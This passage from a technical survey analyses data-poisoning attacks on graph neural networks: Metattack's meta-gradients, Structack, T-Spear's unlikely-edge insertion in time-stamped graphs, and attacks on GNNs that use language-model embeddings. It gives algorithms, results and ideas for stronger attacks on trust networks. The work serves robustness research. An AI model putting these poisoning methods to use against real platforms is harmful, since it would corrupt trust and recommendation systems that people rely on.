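- $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the nodes whose classes the model's owner knows. Training makes it as small as possible.
- $\theta^*$ is the set of weights that training on the poisoned graph produces.
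- $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the quantity the attacker wants to make small. It is a prediction loss with a minus sign in front, so minimising it makes the predictions as wrong as possible.

The attacker wants to maximise the loss on the test nodes but does not know their true classes. One option is to maximise the training loss instead, because a model that cannot fit its training data will probably do badly on other nodes. The other is to train a model on the known classes, use it to predict the unknown ones, and treat the predictions as true. Zügner and Günnemann call these options Meta-Train and Meta-Self, respectively.

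Papers still use this formulation. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) writes the budget out as

$$\frac{\lVert \hat A-A\rVert_0}{\lVert A\rVert_0}\le\Delta$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and $\hat A$ is its poisoned version. The double bars with a subscript 0 count the non-zero entries, so the fraction is the perturbation rate and $\Delta$ is its upper limit.

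Testing every possible set of edge changes is infeasible, even on a small graph. Cora-ML, one of the citation networks in the 2019 experiments, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 citations. An attacker could add or remove an edge between any of nearly four million pairs of papers. A budget of 5% of the citations allows 399 changes, and the number of ways to choose 399 pairs has more than 1,700 digits.

### Metattack, one edge at a time

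Zügner and Günnemann's solution, now known as Metattack, makes one change at a time and picks each with the help of a gradient. Their surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step between the layers:

$$f_\theta(A,X)=\text{softmax}(P^2XW)$$

$X$ holds the attributes of the nodes, and $P$ is a matrix that blends each node with its neighbours, so $P^2$ does this twice. $W$ holds the weights to be learned, and softmax turns the resulting scores into class probabilities. The Meta-Self version runs as follows:

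1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use it to guess the unknown classes.
2. Reset the surrogate to random weights and train it on the current graph for 100 steps, using only the known classes.
3. Measure its loss on the other nodes against the guesses from step 1. Differentiate this loss, back through all 100 training steps, with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. The result for the pair $u,v$ is the meta-gradient $m_{uv}$.
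4. Score each pair as $S(u,v)=m_{uv}(1-2a_{uv})$, where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if not. The bracket reverses the sign for existing edges, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
5. Add or delete the edge with the highest score that the constraints allow, then go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The constraints forbid leaving a node without edges and allow only small changes to the degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on). Enforcing them hardly weakened the attack.

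A toy model with a single weight $w$, which starts at 0, shows why step 3 goes back through training. A labelled paper gets its information through one edge $a$, so the model predicts $wa$ for it, and the correct answer is 1. One training step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.5, sets $w$ to $0.5a$. For an unlabelled paper that does not use the edge, the model predicts $w$. The correct answer is again 1, so the loss on this paper is $\tfrac12(0.5a-1)^2$, which is 0.125 with the edge ($a=1$) and 0.5 without it ($a=0$). Deleting the edge quadruples this loss only because it leaves $w$ at 0 after training.

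An attacker who treated the trained weight as fixed would find no effect, because $a$ does not appear in the prediction $w$. Differentiating through the training step gives −0.25. Since the edge exists, its score is +0.25, and the attacker deletes it. The deletion raises the loss by 0.375, more than the estimated 0.25, because a derivative describes a tiny change and deleting an edge is a large one. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) criticises gradient-based attacks for this reason. One remedy is to average the gradient as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, but that takes many gradient calculations per edge and is practical only on small graphs.

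The 2019 results gave the method its reputation. Zügner and Günnemann revealed the classes of 10% of the nodes, repeated each attack on five different splits, and trained every victim ten times per attack. These are the percentages of nodes that a GCN misclassified:

| Dataset | Clean | Metattack 1% | Metattack 5% | Metattack 10% | DICE 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
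| Citeseer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 28.9 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 11.2 |

Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs with two classes. DICE is a simple rival attack that randomly deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes. On Cora-ML, a 5% attack reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 75.5%, a relative fall of 9.5%, which is equivalent to a 48% relative rise in the error rate. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that used only the words and not the citations.

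Two of the experiments support the idea that the attack works by spoiling training. An otherwise similar attack that ignored the graph's effect on the weights raised the error on Cora-ML only to 17.2%. Zügner and Günnemann also swapped weights between graphs after changing 25% of the edges. Weights trained on the clean graph were still 83% accurate on the poisoned graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate even on the clean graph, so removing the false edges after training would have repaired little.

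The attack's effect on other models varied widely. On PolBlogs, at the 5% rate, it raised the error rate of DeepWalk, which learns embeddings from random walks and uses no attributes, from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than guessing between two classes. On Citeseer, the same kind of attack left DeepWalk's error rate almost unchanged (34.8% before, 34.6% after). With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, the attack raised the GCN's error rate to 34.5% when the attacker could see the full graph, but only to 21.2% when the attacker could see 30% of the nodes.

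Metattack remains a standard test. *RGDM* (2026) presents a new defence and tests it against Meta-Self, which it treats as the most destructive variant of Metattack, at perturbation rates from 0 to 25%.

### Why the added edges join dissimilar nodes

About 81% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML were edge insertions. Insertions between papers from different fields made up 71.4% of all changes, and those between papers from the same field made up 9.4%. Most of the deletions removed edges between papers from the same field.

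Averaging over neighbours explains the preference. Suppose a node has four neighbours from its own class that each send +1 and one from another class that sends −1. The average is 0.6. Adding a second neighbour from the other class lowers it to 0.33, while deleting a neighbour from the node's own class lowers it only to 0.5. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) proves a version of this for an idealised graph, where the gradient is larger on missing edges to the other class than on existing edges to the node's own class. DGTEN's method of recruiting false raters far from the victim exploits the same effect.

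However, the 71.4% is less striking when compared with chance. Cora-ML has seven classes, and if they were equal in size, 86% of random node pairs would come from different classes. The share among Metattack's insertions is 88%. Class mismatch therefore helps distinguish the false edges from real citations, which mostly stay within a field, but hardly distinguishes them from random edges.

DICE's results confirm that class mismatch alone does not explain Metattack's damage. DICE uses the true class of every node and adds edges only between different classes, yet it did much less damage than Metattack. It chooses at random between adding and deleting, so about half of its changes are deletions, which may account for some of the gap. Zügner and Günnemann did not determine what makes Metattack's edges so destructive, but they noticed a slight tendency to connect nodes that have few edges and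 lie far apart.

### Structack: an attack from the network's shape alone

*Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) uses those two tendencies in an attack that needs no surrogate. The attacker sees only which nodes are linked, and has no access to attributes, classes or the model.

The reason for choosing nodes with few edges lies in how a GCN weights messages. A message from node $v$ to node $u$ gets the weight

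$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_ud_v}}$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the two nodes' degrees. If Ana has four edges, a neighbour who also has four gets a weight of 0.25, and a neighbour with 100 edges gets 0.05. This weighting stops very popular nodes from dominating, but it also amplifies obscure ones. A model that takes a plain average, such as Guardian, has no such bias.

The argument for linking distant nodes is similar to the one for recruiting distant false raters. Nodes in the same community (a group with many edges among its members) tend to be alike and are usually a short path apart, so an attacker who knows nothing else about the nodes can join dissimilar ones by linking those that are far apart. Hussain and colleagues tested both ideas by adding 5% more edges, varying the degrees of the nodes they joined and the distance between them. Edges between low-degree nodes and between distant nodes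 did the most harm.

For a budget of $k$ edges, Structack takes the $2k$ least central nodes and connects each of the lowest $k$ to a different one of the other $k$, choosing the pairs to minimise their total similarity. On Cora-ML at 5%, it adds 399 edges between 798 low-centrality papers. Centrality can be the degree or a more elaborate measure such as PageRank, which also depends on how central a node's neighbours are. Similarity can be closeness in the graph or Katz similarity, which counts the paths between two nodes and gives short ones more weight. Structack was tested with 24 combinations of these measures, and seven were about equally good. The table gives GCN accuracy for one of the seven, PageRank with Katz, and for other attacks at the same 5% rate.

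| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Random edges | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| Structack | 71.7 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 76.0 |

Structack matched Metattack on Cora-ML and PolBlogs and did about three-quarters of Metattack's damage on Cora. It had almost no effect on Citeseer, although an attack with access to the model's parameters brought accuracy down to 63.8% there. Random edges did 56% of Metattack's damage on Cora-ML and 63% on PolBlogs, which suggests that any 5% of extra noise would cause much of the damage on these graphs.

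Structack also takes little compute. On Cora-ML, Metattack took 22 minutes, this version of Structack took 1.5 minutes, and the fastest version took six seconds. On Pubmed, a network of 19,717 medical papers, Metattack did not fit into the graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory and had not finished after three weeks on ordinary processors. The fastest Structack took under two minutes. However, Structack adds so many edges to obscure nodes that it distorts the degree distribution, and a statistical test can therefore detect it at a lower perturbation rate than most rival attacks.

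Hussain and colleagues concede that attackers may not be able to link arbitrary pairs of nodes in practice. On a trust platform, linking 399 separate pairs would require controlling at least 399 accounts. Deleting other people's edges is also difficult, but this matters less because four-fifths of Metattack's changes were insertions. T-Spear, an attack on time-stamped graphs, also looks for unlikely edges.

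### Poisoning GNNs that use language-model embeddings

In the experiments described so far, a paper's attributes were mostly simple word counts. Newer systems pass the text through a language model and give the GNN the resulting embeddings. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested whether these embeddings help GNNs resist poisoning.

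The 24 victim models combined eight ways of producing embeddings with three GNNs, which were GCN, GAT (which uses attention) and GraphSAGE (which keeps a node's own information separate from its neighbours'). The baseline was the same three GNNs with older word-based attributes. The four datasets were Cora, Pubmed, a sample of 12,011 Amazon products, and Tape-arxiv23, a sample of 13,167 computer science papers from 2023 or later. Tape-arxiv23 was included because language models may have been trained on the other three datasets, including their labels.

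In the study by Ma and colleagues, the attacker knows the graph, the texts and some of the classes, but not the victim model. Metattack, PGA and DICE aim to reduce overall performance. Metattack and PGA (which concentrates its budget on vulnerable nodes) use perturbation rates of 5% and 20%, while DICE uses 10% and 40% because it is weaker. Nettack and two similar attacks change between one and five edges per target node. Three more attacks alter the texts by adding typos, replacing words or paraphrasing. The researchers trained on 10% of the nodes, tested on 80% and averaged five runs.

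The table shows GCN accuracy before and after Metattack at the 20% rate, with the relative loss in brackets. E5-Large is a fairly small language model fine-tuned on each dataset, and LLaMA-2 is much larger.

| Dataset | Word-based attributes | E5-Large | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 → 74.6 (7.9%) | 84.4 → 80.6 (4.5%) | 81.6 → 77.4 (5.2%) |
| Pubmed | 86.2 → 74.1 (14.0%) | 93.1 → 84.7 (9.0%) | 87.9 → 73.1 (16.9%) |
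| Amazon products | 66.0 → 63.8 (3.3%) | 85.0 → 83.2 (2.0%) | 83.7 → 81.8 (2.3%) |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7 → 51.0 (11.6%) | 73.1 → 70.0 (4.2%) | 71.5 → 64.8 (9.4%) |

Ma and colleagues conclude that language-model embeddings make GNNs significantly more robust in nearly all settings. This is about right for accuracy after the attack but too strong for the share of accuracy lost. On Pubmed, the GCN with LLaMA-2 lost a larger share of its accuracy than the baseline and ended up slightly less accurate. With GAT on Tape-arxiv23, five of the eight enhanced models lost a larger share than the baseline under Metattack, and all eight did under DICE at 40%. These models remained more accurate than the baseline because they had been much more accurate before the attack.

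They attribute the gains to good embeddings already separating the classes, which makes the GNN depend less on neighbouring nodes. The GraphSAGE results on Pubmed fit this explanation. Under Metattack, GraphSAGE lost 6.1% with word-based attributes and 0.2% with E5-Large. GCN lost 14.0% with word-based attributes.

Poor transfer is another possible explanation. If the surrogate used word-based attributes, the attacker chose edges suited to attacking the baseline, and the enhanced models may have benefited from differing from the surrogate. DICE helps separate the two explanations because it uses no surrogate. Under DICE at 40%, the GCN with E5-Large still lost less than the baseline on all four datasets (for example, 8.2% against 13.8% on Pubmed). So the embeddings themselves seem to help, at least when the language model is fine-tuned. An attack planned on a surrogate with the same embeddings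 would be a harder test.

The size of the damage is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Metattack with a 20% budget reduced the baseline GCN's accuracy on Cora by 7.9% in relative terms. In Hussain and colleagues' experiments, a 5% budget caused the same relative drop on a slightly smaller version of Cora. The attack versions and training settings probably differ, and these differences evidently affect the result as much as a fourfold change in budget.

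Altering the texts alone did less harm than altering the graph. The baseline's worst loss was 7.9% from text attacks and 15.5% from Metattack. But models that depend more on text are more vulnerable to attacks on it. When Ma and colleagues combined paraphrased texts with Metattack's edge changes on Pubmed, the GCN with E5-Large fell from 84.7% to 77.1%, while the baseline fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%.

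Ma and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other graph tasks because these tasks all rely on message passing. This is doubtful for trust prediction, because the Bitcoin and Epinions data in the trust experiments consist of ratings and links and include no text that a language model could turn into embeddings.

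## T-Spear: choosing unlikely edges in time-stamped graphs

Metattack and Structack change graphs that have no timestamps. When interactions are time-stamped, two users who would plausibly interact in one month may be an unlikely pair in another. Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) designed T-Spear for this setting and described it in *Spear and Shield* (AAAI 2024). Wang and colleagues used it as the GNN-oriented attack in their tests of CAT because they knew of no other recent poisoning attack on continuous-time GNNs.

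T-Spear attacks link prediction by adding edges, and only adding them, before the victim model's training begins. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or weights but can see every interaction in the dataset, including those that happen after a given false edge, which nobody could know while the stream was still running. In *LoReTTA*, a paper on a later attack, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) object to assuming this much access and argue that a real attacker often has only the training portion.

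### Four limits on the false edges

T-Spear has four unnoticeability constraints. In the formulas, $E$ is the set of real edges and $\tilde E$ is the set of false edges. Each edge joins two nodes $u$ and $v$ at a time $t$. A tilde marks anything that belongs to a false edge.

**Budget.** The number of false edges is at most a fixed fraction $p$ of the number of real ones, rounded down:

$$|\tilde E|\le\Delta=\lfloor p\,|E|\rfloor$$

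On Bitcoin-OTC, with 35,592 ratings, $p=0.3$ allows 10,677 false ones.

The attacker draws each false edge's time from the distribution of real edge times, $\tilde t\sim P_t(E)$, so busy periods get more false edges than quiet ones.

**Recently active endpoints.** If a false edge falls just after the $i$-th real edge, both of its nodes must appear in the last $W$ real edges:

$$\tilde u,\tilde v\in V_{i,W}=\{u_{i-W+1},v_{i-W+1},\dots,u_i,v_i\}$$

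A sudden interaction with an account dormant for years would look suspicious. Lee and colleagues set $W$ to 1,200 edges on every dataset. At each dataset's average pace, this covers about two months of trading on Bitcoin-OTC, a trust network, but only about two hours on MOOC, a record of students opening units of online courses. The constraint is therefore much looser in calendar time on Bitcoin-OTC.

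**Changes per node.** No node may receive more than $N$ false edges. T-Spear works through the stream in batches and keeps $N$ as small as the budget allows:

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{K}{E_{\max}}\right\rceil$$

Here $K$ is the number of false edges required for the batch, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest number of edges that can be drawn between the available nodes without using any node twice. Because the algorithm applies this limit to each batch separately, it prevents sudden bursts but not a slow build-up. A user who is active throughout the history could receive a false edge in nearly every batch.

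### From a surrogate to a list of false edges

The surrogate is a temporal graph network (TGN), the memory-based design by Rossi and colleagues. A small classifier on top takes the embeddings of two nodes at a given time and returns an edge score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat y_{uvt}=\text{clf}\big(h_u(t),h_v(t)\big)$$

A high score means that the surrogate expects the two nodes to interact at that moment. The attack then runs as follows:

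1. Train the surrogate on the clean data to distinguish real edges from random pairs.
2. Divide the stream into batches of $W/2$ edges, which makes 600. Each batch needs $K=\lfloor 600p\rfloor$ false edges, or 180 at $p=0.3$.
3. Draw $K$ times within the batch from the estimated distribution of real times.
4. Take all the nodes that appear in the previous batch, compute their embeddings at the earliest of the drawn times, and score every pair.
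5. Choose $K$ pairs with low scores, without using any node too often.
6. Assign the drawn times to the chosen pairs at random and insert the edges.

Taking nodes from the previous batch satisfies the activity constraint, because even a false edge at the end of a batch joins nodes that were active at most 1,200 edges earlier.

For step 3, T-Spear uses kernel density estimation, which turns a list of observed times into a smooth curve by placing a small bell curve on each one and averaging them:

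$$\hat P(t)=\frac{1}{|E|\,h}\sum_{i}\phi\!\left(\frac{t-t_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of each bell. Drawing a time from this curve is the same as picking a real interaction at random and adding a little random noise to its time. A month with twice as many real ratings therefore gets about twice as many false ones. Lee and colleagues set $h$ to 0.1 without giving a unit. If the unit is the second, as in the datasets, nearly every false edge falls within a fraction of a second of a real one.

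T-Spear uses the same technique to generate any other features an edge needs. In the Wikipedia dataset, each edge is an edit to a page and has 172 numbers describing its text. For a false edit, T-Spear draws these numbers from their distribution over the preceding 1,200 edits. If an attacker generated Bitcoin-OTC ratings this way, about nine in ten false ratings would be positive, as among real ratings, so the attack could not imitate a slander campaign.

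T-Spear uses the surrogate to choose which nodes to link, but it picks the times of those links at random. Steps 3 and 6 make the times plausible but do not select them to do the most damage.

T-Spear is also simpler than Metattack, because it trains its surrogate only once and never estimates how a false edge would affect a trained model. (Pal and colleagues write that the surrogate is used to estimate gradients, but the published algorithm uses only edge scores.) For a fixed window, the running time is therefore proportional to the number of edges. Scoring still takes a lot of computation, because a batch of 600 edges can involve up to 1,200 nodes, which form about 720,000 pairs.

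### Lowest scores against non-overlapping pairs

Step 5 could simply take the $K$ lowest scores in the batch. Suppose that four users, a, b, c and d, were active recently, that the attacker needs two false edges, and that the surrogate gives these scores:

| Pair | ab | ac | ad | bc | bd | cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge score | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The two lowest scores belong to ac and bc. Both edges involve c, while d gets none. To use each user only once, the attacker has three options:

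- ab and cd, with a total score of 1.70
- ac and bd, with a total of 0.17
- ad and bc, with a total of 0.18

The best of these is ac and bd. Its total is only 0.04 higher than the sum of the two lowest scores (0.13), and each user receives exactly one false edge.

Listing the options soon becomes impossible, as 20 users can already be paired off in more than 654 million ways. T-Spear uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the cheapest one-to-one assignment without listing them all. With $x_{uv}=1$ for a chosen pair and 0 otherwise, the problem is

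$$\min_x\sum_u\sum_v\hat y_{uv}\,x_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_v x_{uv}=\sum_v x_{vu}=1,\quad x_{uu}=0$$

Taken literally, this has each user start one edge and end one, so it also allows a ring such as a–c–b–d–a, in which everybody has two false edges. In the example, the ring would total 0.35, while the pairs ac and bd, each counted in both directions, total 0.34 and are still chosen. This ambiguity doesn't affect Wikipedia and MOOC, where edges only run between users and pages or course units.

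One run of the assignment algorithm may not supply enough edges. MOOC has only 97 course units, so a batch can contain at most 97 non-overlapping edges, but T-Spear needs 180 at $p=0.3$. In such cases, the attacker runs the algorithm $N$ times (at least twice on MOOC), each time excluding the pairs already chosen, and keeps the $K$ lowest-scoring pairs from all runs.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the Hungarian rule. Choosing the lowest-scoring edges tends to pick the same nodes repeatedly, which ruins the information about those nodes but may do less harm to predictions overall. It also makes their degrees jump, which is easy to detect. The paper doesn't compare scores for the two rules, so it is unclear how much spreading the edges across more nodes increases or reduces the damage.

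### Why an unlikely edge should do harm

Lee and colleagues choose edges that the surrogate scores as unlikely, reasoning that these will probably disrupt the natural evolution of the graph. The usual training loss for link prediction suggests a more exact reason. During training, a real edge with score $\hat y$ adds $-\log\hat y$ to the loss. The model treats a false edge as real, so one with a score of 0.90 adds only 0.11, while one with a score of 0.05 adds 3.00.

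The pull on the model's weights depends on the slope of this loss. If $z$ is the classifier's raw output before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log\hat y)}{\partial z}=\hat y-1$$

The initial pull on the classifier's output is 0.10 for the likely edge and 0.95 for the unlikely one, more than nine times as strong. The unlikely edge also contradicts the random unlinked pairs that the model is trained on as negative examples.

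This reasoning also suggests that careful selection has a limited benefit, because most random pairs in a sparse network are already unlikely edges. If a typical random pair scored 0.20, its pull would be 0.80. Replacing it with a pair that scores 0.02 would raise the pull only to 0.98. The formula ignores how false edges affect messages and memory, but it gives a reason to expect random edges to be a strong baseline.

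An edge with a very low score is also an obvious candidate for removal, and T-Shield, the defence in the same paper, exploits this.

### Results on four datasets and four victims

Lee and colleagues tested the attack on Wikipedia, MOOC, Bitcoin-OTC and UCI, a record of messages between users of an online community at the University of California, Irvine. They had one victim for each of four designs:

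- TGN has the same architecture as the surrogate.
- JODIE updates a memory of each node with recurrent networks and does not use attention over neighbours.
- TGAT has no memory and applies attention to a node's past neighbours.
- DySAT applies attention to a sequence of snapshots and also has no memory.

The T-Spear experiments used 70% of each stream for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with false edges added to all three parts. The tests scored only the real edges, ranking each against 100 random alternatives, and the results are averages of five runs.

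The T-Spear paper compares its attack with five simpler ones. The first links random nodes. Two more, adapted from Structack, link nodes with few neighbours and nodes with low PageRank, respectively. The fourth links nodes whose neighbour counts have the smallest product, and the fifth links nodes that share few neighbours. All five respect the same four constraints as T-Spear, and all except random linking also use the Hungarian rule. T-Spear and the PageRank attack therefore differ only in how they score pairs, so comparing them is a fair test of the surrogate.

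At $p=0.3$, T-Spear reduced MRR by 18.9% on average over the 16 combinations of dataset and victim. The PageRank rule reduced it by 16.4% and random edges by 14.7%. The averages for each victim, calculated from the published scores, are more informative:

| Victim | Memory | Random edges | PageRank rule | T-Spear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JODIE | yes | 25.1% | 26.7% | 28.7% |
| TGAT | no | 15.1% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
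| TGN | yes | 8.2% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| DySAT | no | 10.4% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| All | | 14.7% | 16.4% | 18.9% |

T-Spear was the strongest attack in 11 of the 16 combinations, although the paper describes it as consistently better than its rivals. In four of those 11, its lead was 0.1 points of MRR (on a scale of 0 to 100), which is no more than the typical variation between runs. Its advantage is clearest against TGN, where it was the strongest attack on all four datasets.

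The averages also combine very different results across datasets. T-Spear reduced MRR by about 27% on Wikipedia and 26% on MOOC, but by 13% on Bitcoin-OTC and 10% on UCI. On the latter two, where every attack did less damage, linking nodes with few shared neighbours reduced MRR by an average of 7.5%, about the same as adding random edges (7.6%). The shared-neighbour rule does not work on Wikipedia or MOOC, because users and items never share neighbours there. Its average therefore excludes those datasets and is not comparable with the overall average for random edges, which includes them and is about twice as high.

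The attacks rank in a similar order when measured by Hit@10, the share of true edges that the model places in the top ten. Hit@10 fell by 13.3% under T-Spear and 10.1% under random edges.

For TGN, Lee and colleagues also published results at lower perturbation rates. The table gives the MRR, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Clean | Random, 10% | T-Spear, 10% | Random, 20% | T-Spear, 20% | Random, 30% | T-Spear, 30% |
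|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 58.7 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.4 | 48.2 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 43.5 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 48.3 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 45.2 |

On Wikipedia and MOOC, T-Spear did more harm than random edges at every budget tested, and the gap grew with the budget. On Bitcoin-OTC with a 10% budget, neither attack had a clear effect, and random edges did slightly more harm. Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise T-Spear in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* for having limited impact under tight budgets. The results on Bitcoin-OTC and UCI fit that criticism, but on Wikipedia a 10% budget still lowered TGN's MRR by 12%.

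### How much the surrogate adds

Random edges did 78% as much damage on average as T-Spear (14.7 versus 18.9 percentage points), and the PageRank rule, which links obscure nodes, did 87% as much. Most of the damage therefore comes from adding 30% more edges between recently active nodes, regardless of which ones are linked. Using the surrogate to choose edges adds 2.5 percentage points of damage over the PageRank rule.

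T-Spear's lead over the PageRank rule depends heavily on the victim model. It was 5.4 points against TGN and 2.0 points or less against the other three. Lee and colleagues conclude that T-Spear transfers to other architectures, and it does harm them, but so do random edges. The part of the damage that comes from the surrogate's scores transfers much less well. Attacks on static graphs also often lost strength when the victim differed from the surrogate.

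Lee and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch between surrogate and victim by varying the length of the surrogate's embeddings from half to four times that of the victim's. The attack on TGN worked about equally well across these lengths on both Wikipedia and MOOC. This is a mild test, because the surrogate and victim still had the same architecture. An attacker who did not know the embedding length would probably not know the architecture either.

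The simple rules might also have closed part of the remaining gap if the versions in these experiments had accounted for the distance between nodes, as Structack itself does. Adding distance would still require no surrogate.

On Bitcoin-OTC, the only trust network of the four, the PageRank rule was slightly more harmful than T-Spear, with an average loss of 13.6% compared with 12.9%. The difference is too small to show that the PageRank rule is better, but the result gives an attacker on such a network little reason to train a surrogate.

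The Bitcoin-OTC result also measures something narrower than trust prediction. Lee and colleagues did not use the ratings' values, so their models predicted only who would rate whom, and a rating of +10 counted the same as one of −10. Because a false edge meant only that one user had rated another, it could mislead a model about who deals with whom but could not make an honest trader look dishonest.

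### Whether memory makes a model vulnerable

Lee and colleagues observe that T-Spear is particularly effective against TGN and JODIE, and attribute this to the memory both models keep. An unlikely edge distorts the memory of both its nodes, and the distortion remains after the edge is no longer recent. TGAT and DySAT use attention to weight each past interaction, which should make them less sensitive over long periods.

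As a simplified example, suppose each node's memory is a single number. Ana's is 0.8, and after each interaction the model replaces it with 70% of the old value plus 30% of her partner's. An interaction with a typical partner at 0.7 changes her memory to 0.77. A false interaction with a stranger at −0.6 changes it to 0.38 instead, a difference of 0.39. Later real interactions gradually shrink this difference, but it can also spread to her partners because their updates use her distorted memory.

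The mechanism is plausible, but the results support it only in part. The two models with memory lost 21.8% on average, compared with 15.9% for the two without it. That gap comes entirely from JODIE. TGN, the other model with memory, lost less than TGAT, which has none, and the difference was large on Bitcoin-OTC (6.4% for TGN and 21.6% for TGAT).

JODIE was also the model most affected by random edges, so its weakness does not depend on T-Spear's choice of pairs. A likely reason is that it relies on memory alone. TGN combines a node's memory with those of its neighbours, so undistorted memories can partly compensate for a distorted one. The experiment cannot isolate the cause because it covers only four models, which differ in many other ways. Running TGN on the same poisoned data with its memory switched off would be a better test.

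The memory explanation also doesn't fit T-Spear's gains over simpler attacks. If unlikely edges were especially harmful to memory, T-Spear should have beaten random edges by a large margin on both TGN and JODIE. Its margin was 6.7 points on TGN, 5.3 on TGAT and 3.7 on JODIE, so careful selection added more damage on TGAT, which has no memory, than on JODIE. The match between surrogate and victim explains TGN's top ranking better than memory does.

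Some of the memory damage may also have occurred after training, because the false edges in the test period kept entering the models' memories during evaluation.

### T-Spear against trust-prediction models

Wang and colleagues applied T-Spear to the trust links in Epinions at rates from 5% to 20%, adding false links only to the training and validation portions. T-Spear did less damage to Medley than their colluding attack, even though T-Spear is the one that targets the model. At 20%, Medley's MRR for observed users fell by 7.75% under T-Spear, compared with 14.3% under collusion. T-Spear's constraints may explain some of the difference, because it must use recently active users and spread its edges among them, while the colluding attack only had to match the overall distribution of dates.

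CAT showed the opposite pattern, with a largest loss of 3.39% for observed users under T-Spear and 0.95% under collusion. Wang and colleagues suggest that T-Spear's surrogate is closer to CAT's architecture than to Medley's or TrustGuard's. This is reasonable in principle, since T-Spear's strong results against TGN apparently show that a close match helps the attacker. CAT and TGN both use attention and encode time gaps with a cosine function. But CAT lacks the node memory that is central to TGN, and Medley also encodes time.

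CAT's results also have a simpler explanation. The colluding attack seems to have raised CAT's MRR for observed users by connecting the network better, so almost any attack without that side effect would have looked more damaging by comparison. For unobserved users, CAT's MRR did not rise, and its largest losses under the two attacks were much closer, at 5.49% under T-Spear and 4.63% under collusion.

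CAT learns from users' product ratings as well as their trust links, but T-Spear's false edges affected only the links. Wang and colleagues note that the surrogate does not account for this variety in the data. To test CAT harder, an attacker could train a surrogate on both kinds of edge and look for unlikely product ratings as well as unlikely trust links.

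## Removing edges, altering timestamps and attacking without a surrogate

T-Spear uses timestamps only to hide its false edges, by giving them plausible times. An attacker could also time changes to do the most harm, or alter the timestamps of genuine edges. A few published attacks time their changes this way, but researchers have hardly studied altering genuine timestamps.

### Attacks on snapshot sequences

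The earliest attacks on changing networks worked on sequences of snapshots. *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant to hide one future link, such as a planned transaction, from a model that predicts the next snapshot from past ones. The attack differentiates the link's predicted probability with respect to every existing or possible connection of one of its endpoints in each snapshot. It tries the most promising change in every snapshot, keeps the one that lowers the probability most, and repeats this up to ten times.

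On a network of leaked emails from the US Democratic National Committee, the method hid 93% of the links that the model had been most confident about. A simpler gradient attack, which did not compare the snapshots separately, hid 54%. In one case that Chen and colleagues traced step by step, the fast version of their method mostly changed recent snapshots. A more exhaustive search did about as well by changing older ones, so the latest snapshots are not always the most harmful to change.

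Sharma and colleagues followed in 2023 with TD-PGD, which moves the entries of the snapshots along the gradient and then forces them back within limits based on how the network normally changes. Scheduling also matters for attacks on other systems. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026) spread fake accounts over snapshots to distort privacy-protected network statistics. They note that a burst in one snapshot is easy to detect, while an attack spread too thinly has little effect.

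The two gradient attacks do not apply directly to continuous time. With five snapshots, the attacker has five tables with an entry for every pair of users and can calculate a derivative for each entry. A stream has no such table, because a new edge could appear at any instant. Lee and colleagues point out that these methods cannot generate continuous timestamps. Deletion also differs, since removing a link from a monthly snapshot removes every interaction between the two users in that month. Both attacks also need full access to the model, and the one by Chen and colleagues is an evasion attack rather than a poisoning attack.

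Pal and colleagues give another reason, that a change to a snapshot influences only that snapshot, but this claim is too strong. The model that Chen and colleagues attacked reads the snapshots in order through a recurrent network, and their attack works because changes to past snapshots alter the prediction for a later one.

An attacker could get around the lack of exact times by giving each change a random time within its snapshot. Jeon and colleagues report average MRR losses of 21% and 22% for the two attacks in tests that included continuous-time models, slightly below the 24% for T-Spear.

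### Altering the timestamps of genuine edges

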